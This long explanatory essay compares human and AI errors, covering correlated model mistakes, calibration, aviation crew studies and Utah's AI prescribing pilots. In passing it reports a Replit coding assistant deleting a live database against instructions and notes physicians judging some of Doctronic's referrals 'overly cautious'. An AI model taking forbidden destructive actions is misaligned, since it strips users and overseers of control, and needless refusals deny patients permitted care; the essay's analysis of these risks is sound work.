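The example combines two problems. One is that errors bunch together, so a bad outcome is ten times worse than the average. The other is that the second reader is redundant. Researchers have mostly measured the second problem, by checking how often different models are wrong about the same thing. If two readers each have an error rate of e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both misread a scan is

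e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e at 10%, this gives the 10 remaining errors in 1,000 if there is no correlation, and 100 if the correlation is perfect, in which case the second reading removes no errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides figures between these extremes. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research cited in the paper. By the formula, a human second reader with a correlation of 0.2 would leave about 28 errors in 1,000, and a second model with a correlation of 0.77 would leave about 79. These correlations come from forecasts rather than scans, so the comparison only illustrates how much the difference could matter.

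Many other studies have found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more answer options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

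People and models may also agree on a wrong answer because it is more tempting than the other wrong options, and an error in the answer key would make accurate models appear to share a mistake. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), a study of document classification, provides evidence that is harder to dismiss. For each pair of models, it divides the number of documents both misclassified by the number at least one misclassified. In one dataset, this overlap averaged 0.52 among generative language models, whereas unrelated errors would have given about 0.13. RoBERTa, an older model with a different design, overlapped with them much less, at 0.24 in one task and 0.27 in another.

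Consulting several models helps an organisation less when the models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. Even so, the vote gave almost none of the protection against error that 15 independent experts would.

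Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. By one measure, the models together did no better than about two independent voters would. The researchers could make small panels more diverse and slightly more accurate by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different errors. This suggests a reason to keep people as second readers for strong models, since a person who is less accurate than the model can still catch errors that another model would repeat.

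Shared mistakes can also harm applicants across a whole job market. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed their favourite quarter of the applicants. If employers had chosen at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Good human recruiters would also agree about some weak candidates, so only part of that 20% reflects shared mistakes.

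People's errors are not independent either, because people share training. Radiologists who learned from the same textbook might all misread the new shadow. Many of the pilots in the Washington stall scenario had spent years practising the same outdated recovery technique, and a second pilot with the same habit would have been a poor safeguard. The 10 errors left after an independent second reading are therefore a best case for people. The forecasting figures suggest that people's errors are less alike than models' errors, but those figures come from one kind of task.

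Bunched errors have the advantage of being easy to find if the truth comes out quickly. Suppose the hospital checks 20 of the new scans against a more reliable test before acting on the rest. If radiologists read the scans, the check finds about two errors, and some 98 remain among the other 980. If a model has misread the shadow, all 20 readings are wrong, and the hospital can stop using the model before it harms anyone else. This advantage disappears when the truth takes months to emerge, or when nobody realises that the scans are of a new kind and need checking.

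Variation between runs can also help, because copies of a model that sometimes answer differently can correct each other's mistakes. Meyerson's system used this to complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. A perfectly consistent agent is more predictable for its employer, but asking it the same question twice gives no new information.

### Knowing when to ask for help

Language models are overconfident on hard questions, like the physicians whose confidence hardly fell on hard cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

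One test asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. Official life tables provide the true probability. With the narrowest margin, one year either way, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

Michael and colleagues mention a simple explanation for this pattern in people. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will not fall far enough when questions get harder or rise far enough when they get easier. The same explanation could apply to models, so the resemblance doesn't show that people and models judge their own knowledge the same way.

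Few studies have given people and AI systems the same questions. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) cites one, by Cash and colleagues, in which people and models were both overconfident and their confidence was about equally informative about whether their answers were right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that three models adjusted their confidence to difficulty less than people do. The models also stated different levels of confidence when told to answer as an expert or a layman, although their accuracy stayed the same. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to check whether an agent's confidence reflects its knowledge or only the role it was given.

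ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with one volunteer on 200 questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place at a particular time. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing honestly among four options gives 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, the volunteer scored 0.105, and five models did worse than honest guessing.

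The two Brier scores are about equal, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly while the volunteer answered 70.5%. If each had stated their own average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's actual score was about half of that, while Gemini's was only 28% lower, so the volunteer was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. One person is very weak evidence, though. The volunteer also had internet access and one minute per question, and may have found it easy to see which questions were unanswerable.

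*SciPredict* (2026) shows a clearer advantage for people on a task that involves real novelty, predicting the results of scientific experiments. Human experts' judgements of how predictable an experiment was tracked accuracy, and even indicated which experiments the models would get right, while the models' confidence did not track their own accuracy. This also counts against Schneier and Sanders, since experts could partly foresee where the models would fail. A laboratory might therefore have its scientists decide which predictions to delegate to a model.

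An agent that asks for help needs to know which of its attempts are likely to fail. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the cases it should hand to a person. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures. They found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but confidence has become better at distinguishing successes from failures only on the customer-service tasks, not on a set of more open-ended research tasks. For GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure only 57% of the time (chance would give 50%), so sending its least confident cases to a person would catch few of its errors.

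*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested what agents do when they should not simply carry on with an analysis. On the tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of 13 agents never made every decision correctly in all three attempts at the same task. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so asking such an agent to try again would not help much.

### Noticing and undoing an error

Agents recover well from some kinds of failure. Rabanser and colleagues made tools, logins and data connections fail at random 20% of the time, and most models still completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the failures. GPT-5.2 completed just as many of the airline tasks. A failed login is easy to notice, but a mistaken belief produces no error message, so the agent has to infer the mistake from results that don't fit the belief.

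The simulated systems of Ji and colleagues test this harder kind of recovery. An agent can propose equations, see how well they fit its experiments, and revise them any number of times. Agents tended to choose revisions that fitted the existing data better over revisions that would have predicted new results better. In one case, DeepSeek's final equations reduced the error on its own experiments by 76% compared with its first attempt, but their predictions were far off for starting conditions it had not been able to try. In 55% of the failed investigations, the agent had already run enough experiments to fit the true equations but had not thought of them.

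People can be misled in a similar way. The pilot of Air France 447 pulled up, which stopped the stall warning but made the real situation worse. Like the DeepSeek agent, he had improved only the signal he could observe. Ji and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether people or AI systems are better at abandoning a wrong explanation.

Noticing an error also helps little if nobody can undo it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that developers should test recoverability in agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, and observes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An employee with the same access could also have deleted it. An employer can reduce the danger from either by keeping backups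 and requiring a second approval for irreversible actions.

### Learning from an error

A person who makes a frightening mistake usually remembers it. A language model's parameters do not change when a conversation ends, so it starts the next one with the same weakness unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of what went wrong.

A written record can help an agent solve a related problem. Ji and colleagues had an agent study one simulated system, then gave the agent's equations to a fresh copy, which had to work out a second system that shared a mechanism with the first. In other trials, they gave the copy the true equations of the first system. Copies that started with correct equations solved the second system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without them. Some of the difference may reflect ability, since stronger agents were more likely to have found the correct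 equations themselves. But the benefit almost vanished when the two systems didn't share the mechanism, which suggests that the record itself helped.

Records can also become outdated. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents did a task on one version of an online service, then a similar task on a version that worked differently. For example, "priority 4" might be the most urgent level in one version and the least urgent in the other. Agents with outdated experience failed at tasks that agents with no experience completed. Kilov's tax accountants had the same trouble with a new law, so people and AI systems share this weakness. An organisation that stores lessons for its agents needs someone to delete the ones that no longer apply.

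AI failures are in some ways easier to investigate and learn from than human ones. After a crash, investigators can study recordings and interview any survivors, but they can't put the same crew back into the same situation with one detail changed. With a model, they can repeat the failed task a hundred times, changing one word at a time. They can also alter the model's internal workings to see what caused the error, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with models but could not do with people. Asking people or models to explain their errors is less reliable. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants defended wrong answers, and Schneier and Sanders warn that language models can invent plausible reasons for absurd answers.

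Corrections also spread faster among AI systems than among people. An airline that changes its stall procedure has to retrain every pilot, and old habits persist, as the Washington scenario showed. Even the warning after the first 737 MAX crash did not prevent the second. A developer can correct every copy of a model at once, including copies that have never encountered the problem. If the new scanner's shadow had caused an error in the hospital's model, one successful update could stop that error in every hospital that used the model.

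For that to happen, somebody has to notice the failure and tell the developer. Rabanser and colleagues call for incident reports and post-mortem analyses like those in aviation, so that organisations learn systematically from agents' failures. They also found that two years of new releases improved calibration and safety much more than consistency, so some faults are evidently harder for developers to correct than others. An update can also introduce a new mistake, which every copy will then make. A hospital can limit that risk by trying the updated model on a few scans first and keeping the old version available.

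## Which people should an AI system be compared with?

A hospital that has tested its model thoroughly still has to decide what score is good enough, which depends on whom it compares the model with. Suppose the model reads 90 out of 100 scans correctly. It would easily beat a member of the public and might beat a newly qualified doctor, but it could lose to the hospital's best radiologist, or to two radiologists who both read every scan. People who want to use the model and people who don't can therefore both quote the same score honestly.

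### The possible comparators

The average person is the easiest comparator to beat at skilled work, but usually an irrelevant one. Hospitals, for example, don't ask untrained people to read scans. The comparison makes more sense for things people would otherwise do themselves. Someone who wakes up with chest pain has to decide whether to call an ambulance, and often has no doctor to ask. A program that advises such people should help them judge better than they would without it, which the models in Bean's trial did not do.

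A licensed practitioner is the natural comparison when an AI system would take over work that any member of a profession may do. But passing the licensing exam is weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. Examiners can keep an exam short because they assume that anyone who passes also has a great deal of ordinary competence, such as noticing that a patient has handed over somebody else's form. Nobody can assume this about an AI system, so it is better to compare the system with practitioners at work.

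The best specialist sets the strictest standard of any single person. That standard is right where an institution would normally refer the case to a specialist, but too strict for a clinic that has nobody to refer it to. Luck can also inflate it. If 20 doctors each have an even chance of solving each of ten hard cases, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will solve eight or more. A researcher who picks out that doctor afterwards as "the best" has set a standard that the same doctor would probably miss next time.

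Teams do much professional work, and their members catch one another's mistakes as long as they don't all make the same ones. Institutions add further checks. In a hospital, these include tests, follow-up appointments and pharmacists who query unusual doses. Comparing a lone AI system with a whole hospital would be as lopsided as comparing it with a lone doctor. A hospital can instead compare its own results with and without the system. This comparison is the most useful one for the hospital's managers, but it is slow, and other changes in the meantime can also affect the results.

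An employer may care most about the person who would otherwise do the work, such as a drowsy engineer at four in the morning. An AI system often does better in this comparison, especially when nobody else is available. Suppose 100 people have a skin complaint and the local clinic has appointments for 60 of them. If the clinic treats 95% of its patients correctly, it helps 57 people. An AI system that is right only 85% of the time could help another 34 by treating the 40 who can't get an appointment.

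That argument assumes that the system's six mistakes do no more harm than going untreated. The wrong acne cream probably doesn't, but telling someone with skin cancer not to worry could be worse than leaving them on a waiting list. The argument also no longer holds if the clinic starts cancelling appointments because the AI system exists, since the patients' alternative is then the clinic they used to have.

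### Flying with one pilot awake

Aviation has the best-documented attempt to choose a comparator. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights, with extra automation, while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO, and hopes it will reduce the number of pilots a long flight needs. EASA requires the new arrangement to be shown to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

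*D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a study that EASA commissioned from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers set out how two pilots handle a range of situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure. For each situation, they asked what would change if one pilot were asleep, and what could make up for it. They drew on earlier research, interviews with the industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They looked for things the second pilot does that would otherwise go undone, and did not calculate accident rates for flights with one or both pilots awake.

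A second pilot can notice that the first is ill. In an older simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A colleague can see someone sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation as well as a person does. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed just after one visit might not be found until the next.

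Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite US accident data from the 1980s in *D-8 Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, a companion study of flights with a single pilot throughout. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The contrast may be exaggerated, because accident data might omit charter pilots who fell ill but landed safely. Even so, 51 recoveries out of 51 is strong evidence for the value of a second pilot.

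Fatigue is a more common form of the same problem. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the resting pilot does not immediately restore a full crew, because sleep inertia can impair a person's thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking. European guidance already lets a pilot nap during the cruise, but for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours at a time.

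The experiments did not show that sleep inertia made crews perform worse: they handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. However, there were few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask before losing the ability to act.

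The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In the A350 experiment, a pilot who was alone when a passenger fell ill chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake lasted until the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. Automation can check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no general replacement for this kind of checking. They also note that a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in, although healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

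Novelty is only part of the problem with flying alone. The researchers warn that a surprised pilot would have no colleague to help, and that some failures, such as a false satellite position, produce no alert and are easy to miss. But falling asleep and needing the toilet are familiar problems, and they would remain even if a lone pilot handled strange failures as well as any crew.

In June 2025, EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. This is weaker than a finding that the arrangement is dangerous. The researchers could not assess how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA left it to the industry to demonstrate equivalent safety, and wants new technology to be proven useful in cockpits with two pilots first.

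This study used the crew as its comparison. If EASA had compared a lone pilot with new automation against a lone pilot without it, the proposal would probably have passed, because the automation would only have had to improve on a lone pilot's performance. The choice of comparison also matters when someone excuses an AI system's failures by replying that humans also fail. The pilots in the surprise stalls of Landman's team flew alone, so citing them compares the system with one pilot instead of a crew. Two pilots can also fail, as the crew of Air France 447 did, but an airline that wants to replace them has to match what they achieve together.

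Regulators accept one pilot on many small aircraft. Rutten and colleagues explain that this is partly because fewer people would die in a crash, and that authorities accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for large ones. The right comparator therefore depends on the stakes as well as the task. Regulators can also tighten the standard for small jets, as the FAA did in September 2026 when it withdrew exemptions that had let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that single-pilot flights had twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights. The FAA also found improper training and falsified records, and it denied or withdrew the exemptions of 13 of 14 training providers, so bad training may explain some of the difference in accident rates.

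### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has chosen a different comparison for AI systems that prescribe medicine. A state office can relax a rule for one company for a limited time, on agreed conditions, to gather evidence about a product. Under one such arrangement, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Under another, which began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne from a questionnaire and a face scan, and issues the first prescription itself.

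Both schemes cover a narrow range of cases. Doctronic may renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and Nolla may treat only mild to moderate acne, with topical medicines such as creams. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the state's prescribing schemes exclude controlled substances, emergencies and patients whose condition is unstable. The systems must hand a case to a person if, for example, the patient seems to be getting worse or the records don't match.

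Oversight then loosens in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes Nolla's version. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month and every case involving a side effect or a handover to a person. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

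The comparator is therefore a licensed physician who looks at the same case, which is appropriate because a licensed physician would normally do this work. But the evaluation also treats the physicians' decisions as correct, so it counts the system as wrong whenever the system is right and the physicians are wrong. Doctronic's early results suggest that this happens. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that its system recommended in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

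These figures come mostly from routine cases, so they are weak evidence about unusual ones. Suppose five of Nolla's first 100 patients have an unusual condition, such as a skin disease that looks like acne. If the system agrees with the physicians about all 95 ordinary patients and is wrong about all five unusual ones, it passes with an agreement rate of 95%.

The requirement of no serious adverse events doesn't fill this gap. In the first stage, physicians can stop a harmful prescription, so the absence of such events may be due to them as much as to the system. Even in the second stage, 500 patients would include only 25 unusual ones at the same 5% rate. If the system seriously harmed one in twenty of those, there would be a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of seeing no serious harm among them.

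Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A test of that size could settle the matter if it included several hundred unusual cases and the company scored them separately. Scoring unusual cases separately would also help once the system is in use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) already requires separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals. A third rate, for patients whom physicians consider unusual, would be more informative than either.

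The system's refusals are the closest evidence on difficult cases. Doctronic's system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the decisions to pass a case to a clinician and called the other 31% "overly cautious". The system therefore agreed with physicians less often on difficult cases, but the disagreements were on the safe side. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reported no serious safety incidents, though physicians were still approving every renewal at that point.

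Critics have objected to the later stages of these schemes. Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic scheme's immediate suspension in April 2026, and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that physicians would end up reviewing cases only occasionally. The strongest defence of the schemes is that they try to keep novel cases away from the AI system instead of relying on it to handle them well. That works for a patient whose condition is visibly unstable, but a patient with an unusual disease and ordinary symptoms can pass every filter. Doctors also find such patients hard to diagnose, as the missed strokes show.

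State officials also point to the care patients would get without the system. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers and long waits. For someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, a system that renews the prescription correctly 91% of the time may be far better than nothing. The same system would be harder to defend to a patient whose own doctor could have renewed the prescription that afternoon.

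### How the mix of cases can reverse a ranking

An overall score can hide poor performance on novel cases even when the comparator is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make errors on 3% of routine cases and 30% of novel ones, while an AI system makes errors on 1% of routine cases and 50% of novel ones. If 5% of cases are novel, the errors per 100 cases are

people: 95 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.35

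AI: 95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.50 = 3.45

The AI system makes about a fifth fewer errors, and a manager who looked only at the totals would choose it. But errors on novel cases may do more damage, because nobody has prepared for them. If each one costs five times as much as a routine error, the weighted totals are

people: 95 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.30 × 5 = 10.35

AI: 95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.50 × 5 = 13.45

People now do better, as they would whenever an error on a novel case counts more than 1.9 times as much as an error on a routine one.

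The ranking can also reverse when costs are equal but novel cases are more common. The AI system has a lead of 2 percentage points on routine cases and a deficit of 20 points on novel ones. If q is the share of novel cases, the two sides are level when

2(1 − q) = 20q

which gives q = 1/11, or about 9%. If novel errors cost five times as much, the break-even share drops to about 2%. The same system might therefore suit a walk-in clinic and be a poor choice for the university hospital to which that clinic sends its puzzling patients. A trial at the clinic would not reveal this unless it reported the two error rates separately.

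So far, everyone in the example works alone. Now suppose that they can refer a case to a specialist, who makes errors on 10% of novel cases. (The benefit would be smaller in a field like political forecasting, where specialists are hardly better than other experts.) People recognise 60% of novel cases as novel and refer them. Their error rate on novel cases falls to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%, or 18%. How much the AI system gains depends on how many novel cases it recognises:

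| | Error rate on novel cases | Errors per 100 cases | Weighted errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 30% | 4.35 | 10.35 |
| People who refer 60% of novel cases | 18% | 3.75 | 7.35 |
| AI working alone | 50% | 3.45 | 13.45 |
| AI that refers 20% of novel cases | 42% | 3.05 | 11.45 |
| AI that refers 50% of novel cases | 30% | 2.45 | 8.45 |
| AI that refers 80% of novel cases | 18% | 1.85 | 5.45 |

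An AI system that refers half of its novel cases has a better weighted total than people who work alone, but a worse one than people who can refer cases. A company selling the system could truthfully report the first comparison, while a hospital with specialists on site would need the second. To match people who can refer, the system would have to recognise and refer about 61% of novel cases, although it would still be wrong about half of the novel cases it didn't refer.

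The table leaves out unnecessary referrals. If the AI system also referred one routine case in ten, the specialist would receive 95 routine cases out of every 1,000, along with the 30 or so novel ones. That is expensive, and it gives a company a reason to make its system less cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals after physicians called some of its refusals too cautious. This would spare some patients a delay, but it could also let more unusual cases through. In the table, an AI system that referred 50% of novel cases instead of 80% would do worse than the people who refer cases, rather than better, even though its error rate on routine cases stayed the same.

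## Is matching human performance enough to justify delegation?

Suppose a hospital's AI system matches the doctors who would otherwise do the work. It makes as many errors as they do on routine and novel cases, its errors do as much harm, and it refers difficult cases to specialists just as often. Whether the hospital should let the system work unsupervised also depends on what people are entitled to demand of a machine, which further accuracy tests can't settle.

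### The case for parity

A missed tumour harms a patient just as much whether a person or a machine missed it. If using a machine harms the same number of patients as relying on people, and equally badly, but is cheaper or shortens the wait, a hospital that refuses to use it loses that benefit without making patients safer. Refusing only because a machine does the work would be a double standard.

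Waiting for a near-perfect system also does harm when the available one is already slightly better than people. Suppose doctors misread 5% of 100,000 scans a year and a system misreads 4%. A health service that waits two years for something better accepts 2,000 avoidable errors. If the system only matches doctors, waiting adds no errors, so the reasons to delegate have to be cost, speed or a better use of doctors' time.

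A hospital in Copenhagen faced this question on the first day it used an AI system to sort patients with knee osteoarthritis. The system misclassified the first patient, and the team was surprised at how sceptical they became. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that they then asked the radiology department's staff how often people and AI could acceptably get this diagnosis wrong. The 44 staff members in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI.

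In an earlier test, the system had an error rate of 13%. People doing a similar task in a research setting differed from experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The staff therefore wanted the system to have about half the error rate of people. The survey was small, and the researchers excluded one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

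### The debate about transparency

Philosophers have debated a similar double standard for explanations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object to the demand that algorithms reveal their inner workings, since nobody demands this of a judge. A judge explains a sentence in terms of beliefs and aims, such as the risk that the offender will reoffend. The explanation may omit influences the judge is unaware of, and nobody can check it against what happened in the judge's brain.

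Zerilli and colleagues argue that if such reasons are good enough from people, comparable ones should be good enough from machines. A bank's algorithm could show how much an applicant's income and debts counted towards a refusal, and what would have changed the result. They think the standard should depend on the stakes of a decision, not on who makes it.

Other philosophers defend a stricter standard for algorithms than for people, and one of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. One could say that the aircraft's automatic system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation is little help to an engineer, who needs to know that the system relied on a single sensor. Engineers can often find and correct such faults in a machine, but nobody can redesign a pilot's brain. On this view, people have a greater duty to understand machines than to understand each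 other, because they choose how to build machines.

The case for equal treatment is in one way stronger for failure than for transparency, because a failure is itself a harm, while people often want an explanation for another purpose, such as an appeal. But opacity matters more under novelty than in routine work. If a bank's algorithm has decided a million ordinary applications, its record shows how it treats them, even if nobody can explain why. For an application unlike any of those, the bank has no relevant record and can predict the decision only by understanding how the algorithm works.

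The philosopher Scott Hill's reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* is especially relevant to novelty. Hill grants that people may be as opaque as AI systems, but argues that human opacity is safer because people's hidden thought processes are much the same from one person to the next and have changed little over a long time, whereas AI systems differ in design and training data and change quickly. An opaque AI system might find "some strange way of fulfilling its instructions" that no person would choose.

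Suppose a doctor and an AI system each get 18% of 500 novel test cases wrong, and the hospital will later see kinds of cases that were not in the test. The hospital can partly predict how the doctor will handle them, because doctors share a great deal of common sense and a wish not to hurt anyone. Even a baffled doctor is unlikely to prescribe something absurd. The same score is weaker evidence of how the AI system will handle those cases.

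Defenders of parity can answer that this calls for more testing without changing the pass mark. People are also harder to predict than they seem. Boeing's engineers mistakenly expected pilots to counter the 737 MAX's unwanted movements promptly. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand explanations from algorithms but not from doctors or judges because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions (described in Young, 2022).

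Hill allows that the difference might disappear if one kind of AI changed as slowly as people do and we had observed it for as long. A hospital could get a little closer to this by keeping the same version of a model for several years, though it would miss improvements.

### Reasons to ask for more than parity

Many people expect machines to outperform humans. Marcus, for example, points out that calculators make no arithmetic mistakes. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, found that most participants expected AI in healthcare to make no mistakes and saw little point in introducing it otherwise. Zerilli and colleagues partly agree, asking why anyone would adopt a tool that was no better than people. They would probably accept a double standard if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

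One argument that matching human performance is enough is that there are too few people to do the work. Lenskjold and colleagues expect a shortage of radiologists, and a system that takes over simple, frequent work gives the existing ones more time for difficult scans. A hospital doesn't require a new doctor to outperform all the others. It has good reason to prefer a more accurate system if one is on sale, but that doesn't mean a system has to outperform the doctors.

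Scale is a more serious concern. Two of the Swedish participants said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI system's systematic errors could be catastrophic. Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions also have very wide effects, such as a supreme court's rulings, which bind a whole country, or a leader's decision to send an army to war. They would apply a stricter standard to any decision-maker, human or machine, when the stakes are this high.

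This answer is consistent, but it concedes most of the practical point. A model that reads scans for a thousand hospitals would have to meet a standard closer to the supreme court's than to a single doctor's. The same number of errors can also be harder to cope with when they happen all at once. If 200 hospitals each make ten serious errors spread over a year, other doctors can probably treat the patients affected. If a faulty update causes all 2,000 errors in one week, hospitals may not have enough beds. Greater accuracy would reduce this danger, but so would introducing updates gradually, which wouldn't require the model to outperform doctors.

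Another objection is that nobody can punish a model, whereas a careless doctor may lose their licence or have to pay damages. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such penalties because their motives can lead them astray. Machines lack these motives, they argue, so the penalties only bring people up to the machine's standard. This reply suits a program that scores loan applications better than an agent with a goal. Such an agent could find a harmful shortcut without greed or laziness, which is the kind of danger Hill has in mind.

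Responsibility also gives victims someone who must answer to them and compensate them. The organisation that uses the system can take on that role, but its liability has less influence at the moment when something unfamiliar happens. A doctor who fears harming a patient has a reason to stop and call a colleague, and a pilot shares the passengers' danger. An organisation has to build similar caution into the system beforehand. Fear doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. The crew of Air France 447 failed to recover the aircraft from a stall even though their own lives were at risk.

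We trust professionals partly because of their training, exams and supervision. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish between checking an agent's credentials and regularly checking its results. They would use both checks for high-stakes work but only credentials for low-stakes work, whether a person or a machine does it. By this standard, matching the human error rate does not justify equal trust until the system has been through comparable checks.

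These objections show that an employer who hires a person gets several things that an error rate doesn't measure, including common sense, a fear of doing harm and someone to hold responsible. They don't show that an AI system has to make fewer errors than people. Matching human accuracy is good enough as a standard of accuracy, but an employer who relies on it has to find substitutes for the other things a person provides.

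### When less than parity is enough

Some work does not require even an equal error rate. If a system makes errors at a rate of a and people at a rate of h, each error costs L, and delegating a task saves s, then delegation pays when

(a − h) × L < s

If an AI system matches human performance, delegation adds no expected harm from errors, so any saving is enough to justify it. Suppose a museum needs captions for 1,000 old photographs. A volunteer takes three minutes per caption and gets 2% wrong, while an AI system takes almost no time and gets 6% wrong. If correcting a caption takes ten minutes, the extra errors add an average of 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 minutes of work per photograph. The system saves about three minutes per photograph, so the museum should use it despite the tripled error rate. If each error instead did as much harm as losing 100 hours of work, the extra errors would do harm equivalent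 to losing four hours per photograph, and the volunteer would be a much better choice.

An error usually does little harm if someone can undo it, but an unfamiliar situation can make a normally reversible action irreversible. Restarting a server is routine, for example, but if a fault has stopped the server from saving its data, a restart may destroy the only copy. A company that lets an agent restart servers freely has judged the risk by how restarts go under ordinary conditions.

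The standard also drops when no suitable person is available, since the alternative may then be no help at all. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a slightly less accurate system would be worthwhile if it reduced a department's workload. They conclude that AI need not have a lower error rate than people if it meets reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

### Nadella's proposal to treat models as insider risks

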